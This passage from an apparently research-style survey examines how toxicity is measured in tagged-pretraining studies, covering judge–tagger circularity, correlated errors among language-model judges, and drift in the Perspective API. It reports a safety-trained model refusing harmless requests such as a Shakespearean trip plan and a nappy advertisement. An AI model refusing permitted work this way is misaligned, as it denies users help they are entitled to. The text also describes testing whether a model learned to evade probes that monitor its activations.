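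For the human evaluation, each of 19 models generated 25 continuations for each of 300 prompts. For each model and prompt, the team kept the continuation with the highest Perspective score and had five people rate it. The next table compares the average human rating with the expected maximum toxicity measured by Perspective. The first five rows show the effect of training on self-generated text.

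| Model | Perspective | Fall | Human raters | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million parameters | 0.56 to 0.39 | 30% | 0.42 to 0.32 | 24% |
| 357 million | 0.57 to 0.42 | 26% | 0.45 to 0.37 | 18% |
| 1.3 billion | 0.57 to 0.43 | 25% | 0.44 to 0.36 | 18% |
| 8.3 billion | 0.57 to 0.44 | 23% | 0.42 to 0.36 | 14% |
| 530 billion | 0.57 to 0.46 | 19% | 0.42 to 0.38 | 10% |
| 1.3 billion, DExperts instead | 0.57 to 0.31 | 46% | 0.44 to 0.28 | 36% |

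Human toxicity ratings fell by a smaller percentage than Perspective's scores for all 14 detoxified models in the study, although the difference was trivial for one. The percentage drop in human ratings was typically about two-thirds of the drop in Perspective's scores.

These results don't establish that the loop caused the whole gap. All 14 models relied on Perspective's scores in training, so none can show how large the gap would be without the loop. People and Perspective may also use the scale differently. All 19 Perspective averages match, to two decimal places, the ones Wang and colleagues report for the full set of about 100,000 prompts, where the continuations were much shorter. The two columns may therefore describe different texts.

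The selection of texts is a bigger problem for finding toxic text that Perspective misses. Raters saw only the continuation that Perspective scored as the most toxic of 25, so they would hardly ever see a sneer that it scored near zero. The study is still a reasonable check for false alarms. The selection also favours texts that Perspective overrates, which may help explain why its average score was higher than the human average for every model.

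Wang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.97 between the two sets of scores, which is very probably why the NVIDIA team didn't use human raters for its tagged models. The correlation is between average scores for 19 models, not scores for individual texts. Averages can correlate almost perfectly even if Perspective is often wrong about single texts and exaggerates every improvement by the same proportion. The result is therefore good evidence that Perspective ranks these models correctly, but weak evidence about how much any of them improved.

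Another result from the study suggests that the choice of labels matters. When the team trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model on comments that human annotators had marked non-toxic, the model's toxicity probability rose slightly, from 59 to 61 per cent. Further training on documents that Perspective had selected reduced it to 43 per cent. The team thinks the comments were more toxic on average. That is plausible, but the team again used Perspective to measure toxicity, and people didn't rate the outputs of the model trained on comments.

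### Guiding classifiers beside outside ones

Researchers who use a classifier to guide a model's writing sometimes report that classifier's results alongside an outside evaluation. Two papers from 2022 did this for models steered to write text with positive or negative sentiment.

In *Mix and Match*, Mireshghallah, Goyal and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2022) generated text by changing one word at a time. They tended to keep changes that improved a combined score from several models, including a sentiment classifier. Because that classifier had helped to choose the outputs, they expected it to score them highly, so they reserved a different classifier for the evaluation.

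MuCoLa, the method in *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models* (2022), adjusts a whole sentence until it satisfies a classifier. For sentiment, the paper reports scores from three outside classifiers, one of which was trained on the same data as the classifier that guided the adjustments. The table shows the share of outputs that each classifier judged to have the intended sentiment.

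| Text | Guiding classifier, or one with the same training data | Outside classifier with different training | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuCoLa, guide trained on film reviews | 84.6% | 77.5% | 7.1 |
| MuCoLa, guide trained on Yelp reviews | 83.6% | 83.0% | 0.6 |

| Text | Guiding classifier | Outside classifier, also trained on Yelp reviews | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix and Match, new text, 12 tokens | 94.3% | 65.1% | 29.2 |
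| Mix and Match, new text, 20 tokens | 96.3% | 65.9% | 30.4 |
| Mix and Match, new text, 50 tokens | 93.8% | 68.6% | 25.2 |
| Mix and Match, edited Yelp reviews | 97.5% | 90.0% | 7.5 |

The largest gap was 30 points, at 20 tokens. Half the texts were supposed to be positive and half negative, so a system that ignored its instructions would score about 50 per cent. The method was 46 points above that level when scored by the guiding classifier, but only 16 points above it when scored by the outside one.

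Not all of this gap comes from the loop. Mireshghallah and colleagues also scored text from PPLM, which their guiding classifier had no part in producing. PPLM's accuracy also fell, from 74.5 to 57.6 per cent, when the outside classifier scored the text instead. About 17 points of difference therefore arose without guidance by the first classifier, and roughly 13 of the 30 points appear to come from using it as the guide. The gap was much smaller for edited reviews, probably because both classifiers were trained on that kind of text.

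The two classifiers in this experiment were also related, since both were BERT models trained on Yelp reviews. Even a related classifier can therefore reveal part of the distortion, though it may miss the rest.

An outside classifier can also be wrong. Mireshghallah and colleagues repeated the exercise with formal and informal language, and the outside classifier labelled as formal only 9.4 per cent of the formal sentences people had written as reference answers. When two classifiers disagree, someone has to read the text to find out which is right.

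MuCoLa is the closest of these cases to toxicity. It used a classifier trained on human-labelled comments from Jigsaw's 2019 competition, and searched for continuations that this classifier scored below 0.01. Perspective still rated at least one continuation toxic for 8.8 per cent of prompts, compared with 52 per cent for ordinary GPT-2. If the risk was the same for every prompt, Perspective rated about 0.4 per cent of MuCoLa's continuations toxic.

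The guiding classifier may not have missed all of these, because the method returned ordinary GPT-2 text when it failed to find a suitable sentence after several attempts. But Perspective is related to the guiding classifier through Jigsaw, so it may have overlooked some of the texts that classifier missed.

The researchers also had people compare MuCoLa with DExperts on 200 prompts. Perspective gave MuCoLa a lower toxicity probability, 0.088 against 0.118, but people preferred MuCoLa in 8.5 per cent of ratings and DExperts in 9.5 per cent, and judged the two equal in the rest. A classifier apparently can't be trusted to rank two good methods when the gap between them is this small.

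### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

More recent work includes similar checks, but on different tasks. In *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?* (Park, 2026), 31 people compared two ways of rewriting 60 hostile sentences. One let a language model change only the words marked as harmful, and the other let it rewrite the whole sentence.

People preferred the full rewrite for 39 sentences and the limited edit for 15, with no clear winner for six. Their most common reason for choosing the full rewrite, given in 36 per cent of those choices, was that the limited edit hadn't removed enough of the harm. The worry about tagged models is similar, since offensive words can be removed while the hostility remains.

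Perspective's scores were consistent with the overall preference for full rewrites. On the 30 sentences from a public hate-speech dataset, its toxicity score fell by an average of 0.53 after a full rewrite and 0.42 after a limited edit. But people's preferences depended heavily on how hostile the sentence was. They preferred the limited edit by 14 to 13 among the 30 sentences that Park classed as strongly hostile, and the full rewrite by 26 to 1 among the 30 milder ones. A combined score based on Perspective and similarity to the original didn't show this contrast, although that analysis used a partly different set of sentences.

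Checks in two other papers supported the automatic results. Three native speakers rated detoxified Arabic posts for *AraDetox* (2026), and their ratings were consistent with the automatic scores. *TIDIER* (2026) reduced hateful content in generated images and then rescored the images with three outside classifiers. These classifiers ranked the competing methods in nearly the same order as the main classifier, with correlations of at least 0.90, but their scores differed. In Wang and colleagues' results, the ranking was also much more dependable than the size of the improvement.

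*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) tests directly for this circularity. The researchers train a language model against probes, small classifiers that read its internal activations. They then test the model with probes not used in training, new probes trained afterwards, and a separate toxicity classifier that reads the text. If only the original probes stopped detecting toxicity, that would suggest the model had learned to evade them without becoming less toxic.

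### The gap in the evidence on tagged pretraining

Of these experiments, only Quark trained a model on tagged text and had people rate the outputs, and it added the tags after pretraining. Korbak and colleagues relied on Detoxify, the NVIDIA team relied on Perspective, and Gehman and colleagues rated only ordinary GPT-2 outputs.

The two-thirds ratio from the self-generated text study can't be used to correct the 92 per cent drop that Korbak and colleagues measured, because it comes from a different classifier, much weaker detoxification, and texts chosen for their high scores. Applied to a tagged model, the ratio could understate the real drop in toxicity if most of the remaining flags are false alarms, or overstate it if raters would have found many toxic texts among those with low scores.

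## Is a language-model judge an independent check?

A language-model judge can be an independent check, but choosing one from another developer doesn't guarantee independence, because language models from different companies often make the same mistakes. In recent tagging studies, these judges also tend to be used to detect answers that help with a harmful request, rather than toxicity. A model that passes such a test could still write travel articles that insult local people.

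### Who tagged and who judged

Maini and colleagues rated web text for harm with both a small classifier trained on GPT-4o-mini's ratings and Qwen 2.5-7B, a language model from Alibaba. The ratings ran from 0 to 5 under one written scoring guide. The team used the higher of the two ratings because they cared more about catching harmful text than about avoiding false alarms.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) reused this data in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* to study how early in pretraining safety interventions should start.

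*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) puts the tags after the text instead. (This is a different team from the one that trained models on 4chan posts.) Qwen3Guard, a small safety classifier also from Alibaba, labels each segment of a few hundred tokens with a verdict such as "Safe" or "Unsafe: Violent". The model learns to label its own writing in the same way and to stop after an unsafe verdict.

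| Study | Source of the tags | Judge of the outputs | Known link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues | Qwen 2.5-7B and a classifier taught by GPT-4o-mini | HarmBench classifier for harm, GPT-4o-mini for helpfulness | GPT-4o-mini had both roles, but not for harm |
| Sam and colleagues | The same | The same | The same, and GPT-4o-mini's ratings also served as test labels |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3Guard | Mainly GPT-5.4-mini | None |
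| *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* | Web address of the page | Detoxify | None |

The HarmBench classifier is a language model trained to decide whether an output carries out a particular harmful behaviour. Andy Zou co-wrote both the HarmBench paper and the one by Maini and colleagues, but that is only a weak link between the judge and the taggers. The link would be stronger if an OpenAI model had labelled the classifier's training examples, because the judge and one of the taggers could then have learned some of the same mistakes.

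None of the four studies used a language model to judge whether a tagged model's everyday writing was toxic. Only the study in the last row measured toxicity, and it used Detoxify's "unbiased" model.

### Where the labeller's opinion counts as the truth

The loop can return at other points in a study, even when the main judge is separate.

Maini and colleagues tested their taggers against GPT-4o-mini ratings held back from training and found that older filters, such as a profanity checker, did very poorly. But this test counts every disagreement with GPT-4o-mini as an error. A profanity checker could hardly have done well, because the scoring guide covers far more than toxicity. Even mild financial advice without a disclaimer gets 2 points.

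Some human ratings confirmed that the Llama models the team had tried as taggers raised too many false alarms. One Llama model gave 4 out of 5 to an article about motorised sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation exposure. That comparison supports GPT-4o-mini's judgement on harmless text, but it doesn't show how much harmful text GPT-4o-mini misses.

Detoxify wouldn't have been a fully independent check either. It was trained on Jigsaw data, and the smaller classifier's training examples included 3,000 comments labelled toxic in a Jigsaw collection.

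Sam and colleagues trained probes to separate safe from unsafe web text using a model's internal activations, with GPT-4o-mini's ratings as the correct labels. The probes did best when the safety measures, including tags, had been in place from the start of pretraining. We would expect this if more training on predicting the tags helps a model learn the labeller's distinction. The result doesn't show that the model's representation of harm is closer to human judgment.

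The HarmBench classifier's results on timing were different. With ordinary text generation, models were safest straight after pretraining if their safety measures had started 20 or 60 per cent of the way through it. Starting at the beginning was best only when the software steered the model away from the warning tag as it wrote. So the probes' success didn't predict which model would be safest in ordinary use.

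The source of the true labels is harder to trace in Li and colleagues' classification test, which measured whether their models could tell safe from unsafe text in four public collections. Most of these collections contain labelled prompts but no responses, so the team had another Alibaba model, Qwen2-72B, write them. They don't name anyone who labelled those responses. They describe the procedure as a way to get truly unsafe outputs, which suggests that they gave each response its prompt's label.

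If so, a harmless or rambling reply to a dangerous question would count as unsafe, and a model that correctly called it safe would be marked wrong. Adding verdicts to pretraining as well as to later training raised the share of unsafe responses the model recognised from 61.0 to 87.6 per cent, but lowered its accuracy on safe ones from 98.6 to 93.9 per cent. Much of the gain is probably real, but some of it could come from the model calling doubtful text unsafe more often.

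### What the separate judges found

Maini and colleagues tested models straight after pretraining by giving them the openings of harmful texts to continue. The HarmBench classifier labelled 44 per cent of the continuations harmful for a model trained in the standard way and 11 per cent for theirs.

The tags were only partly responsible for the result. The team had also rewritten harmful passages with explanations of the danger, turned the worst passages into conversations in which an assistant refuses, and added moral lessons based on those refusals. They measured each step's contribution after some further training on school maths, which tends to weaken a model's safety training.

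| Pretraining data | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only text rated 0 for harm | 43.8% |
| With rewritten passages added | 33.6% |
| With refusals added | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons added | 20.0% |

The full method, with tags, lowered the rate to about 8 per cent. The total drop was about 30 percentage points, so nearly 19 of those came before the tags. Li and colleagues also say that the tags work much less well without the special search that avoids them during generation, so the last 12 points or so may not be due to the tags alone.

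Maini and colleagues also compared a model at 8 per cent with one at about 30 per cent. Both were trained with tags, but the one at 30 per cent had gone through standard pretraining and saw tags only in instruction tuning, the later stage in which a model learns to follow requests. If "standard pretraining" means raw web text, that model also wasn't trained on the rewritten passages, refusals and moral lessons, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of early tags.

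Li and colleagues' comparison is cleaner because they varied the stage at which they added the verdicts. In one test, they gave the model the first few characters of a harmful answer and let it continue. A simple program then searched the result for standard refusal phrases, and GPT-5.4-mini separately judged whether the answer complied with the harmful request.

| Verdicts added during | No refusal phrase found | Unsafe according to GPT-5.4-mini |
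|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 91.9% | 64.2% |
| Pretraining only | 91.1% | 65.5% |
| Later training only | 31.2% | 17.7% |
| Both stages | 10.9% | 7.5% |

Comparing the last two rows isolates the effect of adding verdicts to pretraining when later training also contains them. The rate of unsafe answers fell by more than half on both measures. The phrase-matching program works so differently from Qwen3Guard that a shared blind spot is unlikely to explain the whole drop. In the second row, however, verdicts in pretraining alone made almost no difference.

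The trained model's verdicts may have influenced GPT-5.4-mini's grades in this test. The model writes its verdicts into its answers, and GPT-5.4-mini's instructions don't mention them. If they were still in the graded text, an "Unsafe" at the end could have made an answer look more like a refusal. Removing the verdicts before grading would rule this out.

### A new judge often answers a different question

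The HarmBench classifier and GPT-5.4-mini both judged whether an answer carried out a harmful request, but they used nearly opposite rules for doubtful cases. HarmBench doesn't count vague or very short answers as successful attacks, or ones that merely discuss the behaviour. Li and colleagues count vague and very short answers, any sign of willingness to help, and discussion without a firm refusal. Both teams call the result an "attack success rate".

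Some invented outputs show how far these standards differ from each other and from toxicity.

| Output | Toxic? | Harmful by HarmBench's rules? | Harmful by the rules of Li and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The remark about the spoons, in an ordinary travel article | Yes | No | No |
| A calm, detailed guide to tax fraud, on request | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Sure, I can help with your tax fraud," and nothing more | No | No | Yes |
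| "No, and you're a moron for asking," in reply to the same request | Yes | No | No |

A judge that applied HarmBench's rules perfectly would still not flag the remark about the spoons, since nobody had asked for anything harmful. The scoring guide that Maini and colleagues gave their taggers does cover it, giving prejudiced remarks about a group 3 out of 5 even without aggressive intent. If the taggers missed such remarks, the model would learn them as ordinary text, and HarmBench's rules would not require its classifier to flag them.

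The choice of scoring rules can also change a result several-fold. In another of Li and colleagues' tests, 89.9 per cent of the ordinary model's answers contained no refusal phrase, but GPT-5.4-mini judged only 21.2 per cent of them unsafe. The team explains that small models sometimes write something irrelevant or incoherent instead of refusing or helping.

The HarmBench classifier is a better judge than Detoxify of whether a model helps with dangerous requests, since Detoxify would presumably give the polite guide to tax fraud a very low score. But the HarmBench classifier doesn't measure toxicity, so the drop from 44 to 11 per cent can't confirm or correct the 92 per cent drop in toxicity that Korbak and colleagues measured with Detoxify. A team that wanted a second opinion on toxicity could ask a language model to score outputs using the definition of toxicity. That judge would measure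 toxicity, though it might still share the tagger's errors.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong.

| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
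|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, a Stanford leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The chance figures assume that all the wrong options are equally likely to be chosen. They rarely are, so some of the overlap comes from the questions themselves. That overlap still matters for a tagging study, because two classifiers may both rate a veiled insult as harmless for the same reason.

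Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on the Hugging Face leaderboard. On HELM, this agreement was also about 5 points higher for each standard deviation increase in either model's accuracy. The best judge available may therefore be among the most likely to share a good tagger's errors.

Models from different companies may not be independent. On HELM, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A tagger and a judge with no known link could be just as closely related.

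The third dataset is closer to toxicity because it also concerns a matter of opinion. Twenty models rated how well job applicants' CVs suited vacancies, and the researchers rated 450 of the pairings by hand. For models of average accuracy from different companies, differences from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. The human ratings could account for part of this correlation. If the human rater is unusually harsh on one applicant, every model will seem too generous. Toxicity labels can produce the same effect, so researchers need several raters per text before they treat a disagreement as the model's error.

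Polling more models may not solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 benchmark of legal questions, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the correct answer often lost the vote.

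### Accuracy can matter more than family

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested whether pairing models from different families helps. They had pairs drawn from 15 open models in five families judge whether factual claims were true, and mainly measured how often both models accepted the same false claim. The equivalent for toxicity is a toxic text that both the tagger and the judge pass.

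The rate follows from three numbers. If the tagger misses a share m₁ of toxic texts, the judge misses a share m₂, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, then the share that both miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)].

With one type of probe, pairing different families reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type, the rate of shared errors was slightly higher across families (8.9 per cent) than within them (8.4 per cent). The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent, so the particular pair mattered far more than whether its members came from the same family.

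We can see why by applying the formula to four possible judges, assuming, as in the earlier worked example, that a tagger misses 30 per cent of toxic texts.

| Judge's own miss rate | Correlation with the tagger's misses | Share of the tagger's misses that the judge also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.36 | 55% |
| 30% | 0.26 | 48% |
| 15% | 0.36 | 35% |
| 15% | 0.50 | 42% |

Switching to a judge from another family, as in the second row, helps a little. Halving the judge's miss rate helps more, even if the better judge's misses are more closely correlated with the tagger's. Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared probes with the models' written answers. The probes shared fewer errors than the written answers did (9.1 per cent against 13.3), but only because the probes were more accurate, and their errors were at least as strongly correlated.

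The table leaves out shared false alarms, so a judge also needs testing on harmless text.

The language-model judge in Li and colleagues' study may be an independent check, because Qwen3Guard has only 0.6 billion parameters and Hossain and colleagues found that small open models shared few errors with the most capable ones. But Hossain and colleagues tested a different task, and a small classifier trained on a large model's labels could learn that model's mistakes.

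Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without human labels. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, whichever claim is true. The method misses any case in which both models confidently accept the false claim and reject the true one. It also has no obvious equivalent for toxicity, since a harmless remark about the valley people has no opposite that must be toxic, so people still have to label the texts in a tagging study.

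### Judges that favour their relatives

Shared errors can also make a judge overrate particular models. Kim and colleagues took the most accurate model from each company on HELM and used its answers as the answer key for marking all the others. If the judge and another model gave the same wrong answer, the judge marked it correct. Each judge therefore overrated models less accurate than itself, especially ones from its own company, and underrated models that were more accurate. Kim and colleagues recommend checking every pairing of judge and model against correct answers.

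Preference leakage is a related problem in which a judge favours a model because the judge, or a model related to it, helped produce the training data. The risk is clearest when a model related to the judge wrote the training text, since the trained model may pick up its style. A tagger usually contributes only a label, so the judge has less style to recognise. The judge could still favour the new model's outputs if it and the tagger tend to rate the same texts as "good".

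Both kinds of influence were possible in Maini and colleagues' study. GPT-4o-mini's ratings had shaped the tags. A Llama model rewrote the harmful passages, but GPT-4o had helped the team refine the instructions for rewriting and had written examples of good rewrites. GPT-4o-mini then judged how helpfully the finished models answered 300 harmless requests that looked harmful, and the team concluded that their method did not appear to reduce helpfulness.

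That conclusion held only partly when Li and colleagues tested the same team's released model on 300 everyday requests. With GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, the released model scored 88.7 per cent for helpfulness, against 93.7 per cent for their own ordinary model. It refused to plan a trip to Japan in Shakespearean style, on the grounds that this would be culturally inappropriate, and to write an advertisement for nappies.

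Preference leakage may not explain the difference, because the requests and the comparison models also differed, and both judges came from OpenAI. Testing whether GPT-4o-mini's judgments were too generous would require having both judges and people rate the same answers.

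## What happens to results when a scoring API changes or closes?

Perspective's score for a given text can change over time, although we have so far assumed that a classifier's scores are fixed. Perspective is an API, a service that programs use over the internet, and Jigsaw can replace the model behind it at any time. A researcher who sends the same sentence a year later may get a different score, and the reply contains no version number to show whether the model has changed.

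Jigsaw has a good reason to retrain the model, since people keep inventing new slurs and coded insults. Retraining gives a newspaper that moderates its comments with Perspective a better tool, but a researcher who wants to compare this year's scores with last year's can't get the old model back. Jigsaw posts some changes in an online group, but it has told users there that it can't announce every update, according to Pozzobon and colleagues.

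By contrast, ORES, which estimates whether an edit damages Wikipedia, returns a version number with each score, so anyone can see when the model has changed. Scores can still change between versions. In an example from Wikimedia's *New models coming to ORES* (2016), the probability that an edit is harmless rises from 0.71 under version 0.1.1 to 0.82 under version 0.1.2.

### Drift in RealToxicityPrompts

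In February 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues put RealToxicityPrompts through Perspective again and compared the results with the scores published in 2020.

| | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Average score of the prompts | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Whole sentences scoring below 0.25 | about 25,000 | 48,600 |
| From 0.25 to 0.5 | about 25,000 | 25,796 |
| From 0.5 to 0.75 | about 25,000 | 19,719 |
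| 0.75 or above | about 25,000 | 5,228 |

Based on the counts, the number of toxic prompts fell by 46 per cent. Pozzobon and colleagues write 49 per cent in their text, perhaps because they rounded the new count down to 11,000, and Hartmann and colleagues repeat that figure.

About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 went the other way. Some of the largest changes clearly corrected mistakes. The score for "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02, and the score for a line about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01. The score for a prompt containing "bullshitters" rose from 0.10 to 0.78.

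Most of the changes are harder to judge. Many of the prompts that stopped counting as toxic contained words such as "black", "white" and "sex". The newer version may wrongly flag fewer harmless mentions of race and sex, or it may miss more abuse.

Some of the fall would probably have happened with any new classifier, even an equally strict one. Gehman and colleagues chose many sentences for their high scores, so the collection includes many that the old version overrated. A classifier with different faults would give many of those lower scores.

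That can't be the whole explanation, because scores also fell for model-written text, which nobody had selected by score. Pozzobon and colleagues report that GPT-3's expected maximum toxicity on toxic prompts fell from 0.75 to 0.62, even though its outputs were unchanged.

Perspective's other scores drifted too, and those for threats and severe toxicity changed the most. The general toxicity score was among the three that changed least.

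### Old scores next to new ones

Drift in an API's scores does little harm if researchers score every method's outputs on the same date. But they often copy older methods' scores from earlier papers and score only their own outputs. Perspective's scores have mostly fallen, so the newer method then looks better than it is.

UDDIA, a method Yang and colleagues published in 2022, is an example. It adjusts a model's choice of words as the model generates text. They compared its scores with those reported for older methods in the 2021 DExperts paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same UDDIA outputs a few months after publication, expected maximum toxicity had dropped from 33.2 to 23.6 per cent. They found no announcement from Jigsaw that would explain the drop.

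That is a fall of 29 per cent with no change to the text. In the study by Wang and colleagues, training on self-generated text lowered the same measure by 19 to 30 per cent, so drift can be as large as the effect of a real detoxification method.

The older methods' scores fell as well. On a scale from the least toxic method to the most toxic, rescoring moved UDDIA about a tenth of the way towards the toxic end by expected maximum toxicity, and hardly at all by the other two measures. The GPT-2 model trained further on the least toxic documents moved towards the less toxic end by 15 to 28 per cent of the scale, depending on the measure. Its old scores came from the same paper as the other older methods' scores, so differences in scoring date probably don't explain its move. The newer version of Perspective seems to have lowered scores more for some methods' outputs than for others.

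The Quark study may have the same problem. Its toxicity probabilities for GPT-2, DExperts and the further-trained GPT-2 match those in the DExperts paper to three decimal places, so Lu and colleagues probably reused scores from 2021 and scored Quark's own outputs in 2022. Drift of the size measured so far is much too small to produce Quark's 15-fold drop in toxicity probability, but it could have made the drop look larger.

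Leaderboards are vulnerable to API changes because they add models over time. HELM, the Stanford leaderboard, scored each model's outputs when the model joined and did not update the scores afterward. In April 2023, when HELM was about six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of all 37 models. The toxic fraction on toxic prompts changed for only 13 of them, in some cases very slightly, but this caused 24 changes in rank.

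OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd as its toxic fraction fell from 0.107 to 0.090. Another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, dropped three places even though its score stayed at 0.101. The least toxic models stayed near the top. Most of these came from Cohere, where Pozzobon and colleagues worked.

Rescoring the outputs isn't enough if the prompts keep their old labels. When Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored HELM's prompts, the toxic fraction for text-curie-001 rose from 0.090 to 0.128, above HELM's original published figure. Relabelling removes prompts such as the one about the IoT product from the toxic group. The remaining prompts are more provocative on average, so models continue them with more toxic text. Reusing the 2020 labels with newly scored outputs was standard practice at the time, and it made models look less toxic than consistent scoring would have.

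### A failed experiment that looks like a success

In a tagging study, drift can combine with the loop. Suppose the developers of classifier A, from the earlier worked example, retrain it. The new version flags 80 per cent of the toxic passages that the old one caught, but only 10 per cent of those the old one missed. It repeats only a fifth of the old false alarms and adds no new ones.

| Ordinary text | Passages | Flagged by old version | Flagged by new version |
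|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, caught by the old version | 3,500 | 3,500 | 2,800 |
| Toxic, missed by the old version | 1,500 | 0 | 150 |
| Harmless, flagged by the old version | 1,900 | 1,900 | 380 |
| Harmless, passed by the old version | 93,100 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,400 | 3,330 |

Suppose a team uses the old version to tag its training text and to score an ordinary model, whose output is the same mixture as in the table. A year later, the team trains a model on the tagged text and scores it with the new version. The training has failed completely, so the tagged model's output is exactly the same as the ordinary model's.

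The ordinary model scores 5.40 per cent on the old version and the tagged model scores 3.33 per cent on the new one. The apparent 38 per cent reduction in toxicity is entirely due to drift between the versions. If the team kept the ordinary model's outputs, it can rescore them with the new version, and both models then score 3.33 per cent.

If the tags work as they did in the earlier example, where true toxicity fell from 5 to 1.93 per cent, the new version flags 476 of the tagged model's 100,000 outputs, or 0.48 per cent.

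| Ordinary model scored by | Tagged model scored by | Measured drop |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | Old version | 10-fold |
| Old version | New version | 11.3-fold |
| New version | New version | 7-fold |
| An unrelated classifier | The same unrelated classifier | 2.2-fold |

The true drop is 2.6-fold. Rescoring the ordinary model removes the drift, but the measured drop is still far too large because the new version misses most of the toxic passages that the old one missed. The unrelated classifier in the last row has the same overall error rates as the new version, but its errors are independent of the old version's, so it catches 59 per cent of toxic passages whether or not the old version caught them.

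A retrained version could be more independent of the old version than this. If it caught half of the toxic passages the old version missed, instead of a tenth, the measured drop would be about 3.6-fold.

The RealToxicityPrompts scores suggest that the 2023 version of Perspective added little as a check on the 2020 version. Of the 77,272 prompts that the 2020 version rated non-toxic, the 2023 version flagged only 232, or 0.3 per cent. The 2020 version had already flagged about 98 per cent of the prompts that the 2023 version flagged. The overlap would probably be smaller in ordinary text, because the collection contains so many sentences that the 2020 version scored highly. The counts also can't show how many of those 77,272 prompts people would call toxic.

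The versions also share an origin. Jigsaw's *Research* describes Perspective as the joint work of Jigsaw and Google's Counter Abuse Technology team, so it is safer to treat the versions as related classifiers.

### The end of Perspective

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the Perspective API's last day of service. Jigsaw had emailed users about the closure by 8 January, when qixils (2026) quoted the email in *Add Perspective API*. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access or higher quotas after February, and it offers no help with moving to another tool. There was no sign of an extension in early December 2026.

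After Perspective closes, nobody will be able to correct a comparison by rescoring the old outputs with it. Published scores will remain, but each will come from whichever version was running when the outputs were scored, and many papers don't give that date. Researchers who already have access can still rescore their saved outputs before the end of the year.

Between 22 May and 28 August 2026, Hartmann and colleagues sent 6,162,826 records from 77 public datasets to Perspective and archived the scores it returned for 5,897,618 of them. Most of the failures were in languages Perspective doesn't support. The archive gives six scores for each text, including toxicity, insult and threat, along with the time of the request, which is the closest available substitute for a version number.

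The archive covers RealToxicityPrompts, nearly two million records from Civil Comments, and almost 197,000 records from the toxicity data of Korbak and colleagues. Researchers can use it to see how Perspective's scores for a text changed between 2020 and 2026, or to compare a new classifier with Perspective on the same texts. It doesn't include the texts, so users have to find them in the original datasets, and some social media posts may have disappeared.

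The archive can't score new text, including the output of newly trained models. It also can't recover the versions that were running in 2020 or 2023.

Someone could train a new classifier on Perspective's 5.9 million scores and use it to score new outputs. But it would probably reproduce Perspective's systematic errors and add its own. If Perspective had also tagged the evaluated model's training text, the evaluation would still be circular.

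Saved outputs are more useful than saved scores because researchers can run them through any classifier. A team with a new model in 2027 could use the same new classifier to score both its own outputs and old ones. Pozzobon and colleagues could do their study only because other teams had published or shared their outputs. The study's data is available as Cohere Labs' *black-box-api-challenges*. Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to publish outputs, scores and scoring dates.

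For leaderboards, they recommend a control set, a fixed group of texts that the organisers rescore whenever they add a model. If those scores change, the organisers should rescore every model and either remove any result they can't update or mark it as out of date. This remains good advice for any scoring service that can change without notice.

### Do the replacements drift too?

| Tool | What can change under the same name | How to keep it fixed |
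|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | The weights that a model name loads | Save a copy of the weights and software |
| OpenAI's moderation service | The model behind the name "omni-moderation-latest" | Request a dated version while OpenAI still offers it |
| Open-weight guard models | The written instructions | Save the weights and publish the exact instructions |

**Detoxify** is the easiest to keep unchanged, since researchers can save their own copy. But the same model name hasn't always loaded the same weights. According to Unitary's *Detoxify*, the company replaced the "unbiased" model in September 2021 and the "multilingual" one in October 2021, so the same code could give different scores before and after those dates.

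The new "unbiased" model was trained on data from the first Jigsaw competition as well as the second. Its test score rose only from 93.64 to 93.74, but a small change in the overall score can hide larger changes for particular kinds of text.

The later releases listed in ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of detoxify* changed only the software. According to Unitary, the October 2026 update also changed only the software. Several of these releases kept Detoxify working with newer versions of other programs, so the software is worth saving along with the weights. A paper should also state which release it used and where the weights came from.

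A saved copy never drifts, but it also never learns new slurs, and it does nothing about circularity.

**OpenAI's moderation service** is free, like Perspective, and runs on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI directs users to "omni-moderation-latest", an alias that can point to a different model later. In a guide, OpenAI warns that it plans to keep upgrading the model and that rules based on its scores may need recalibrating.

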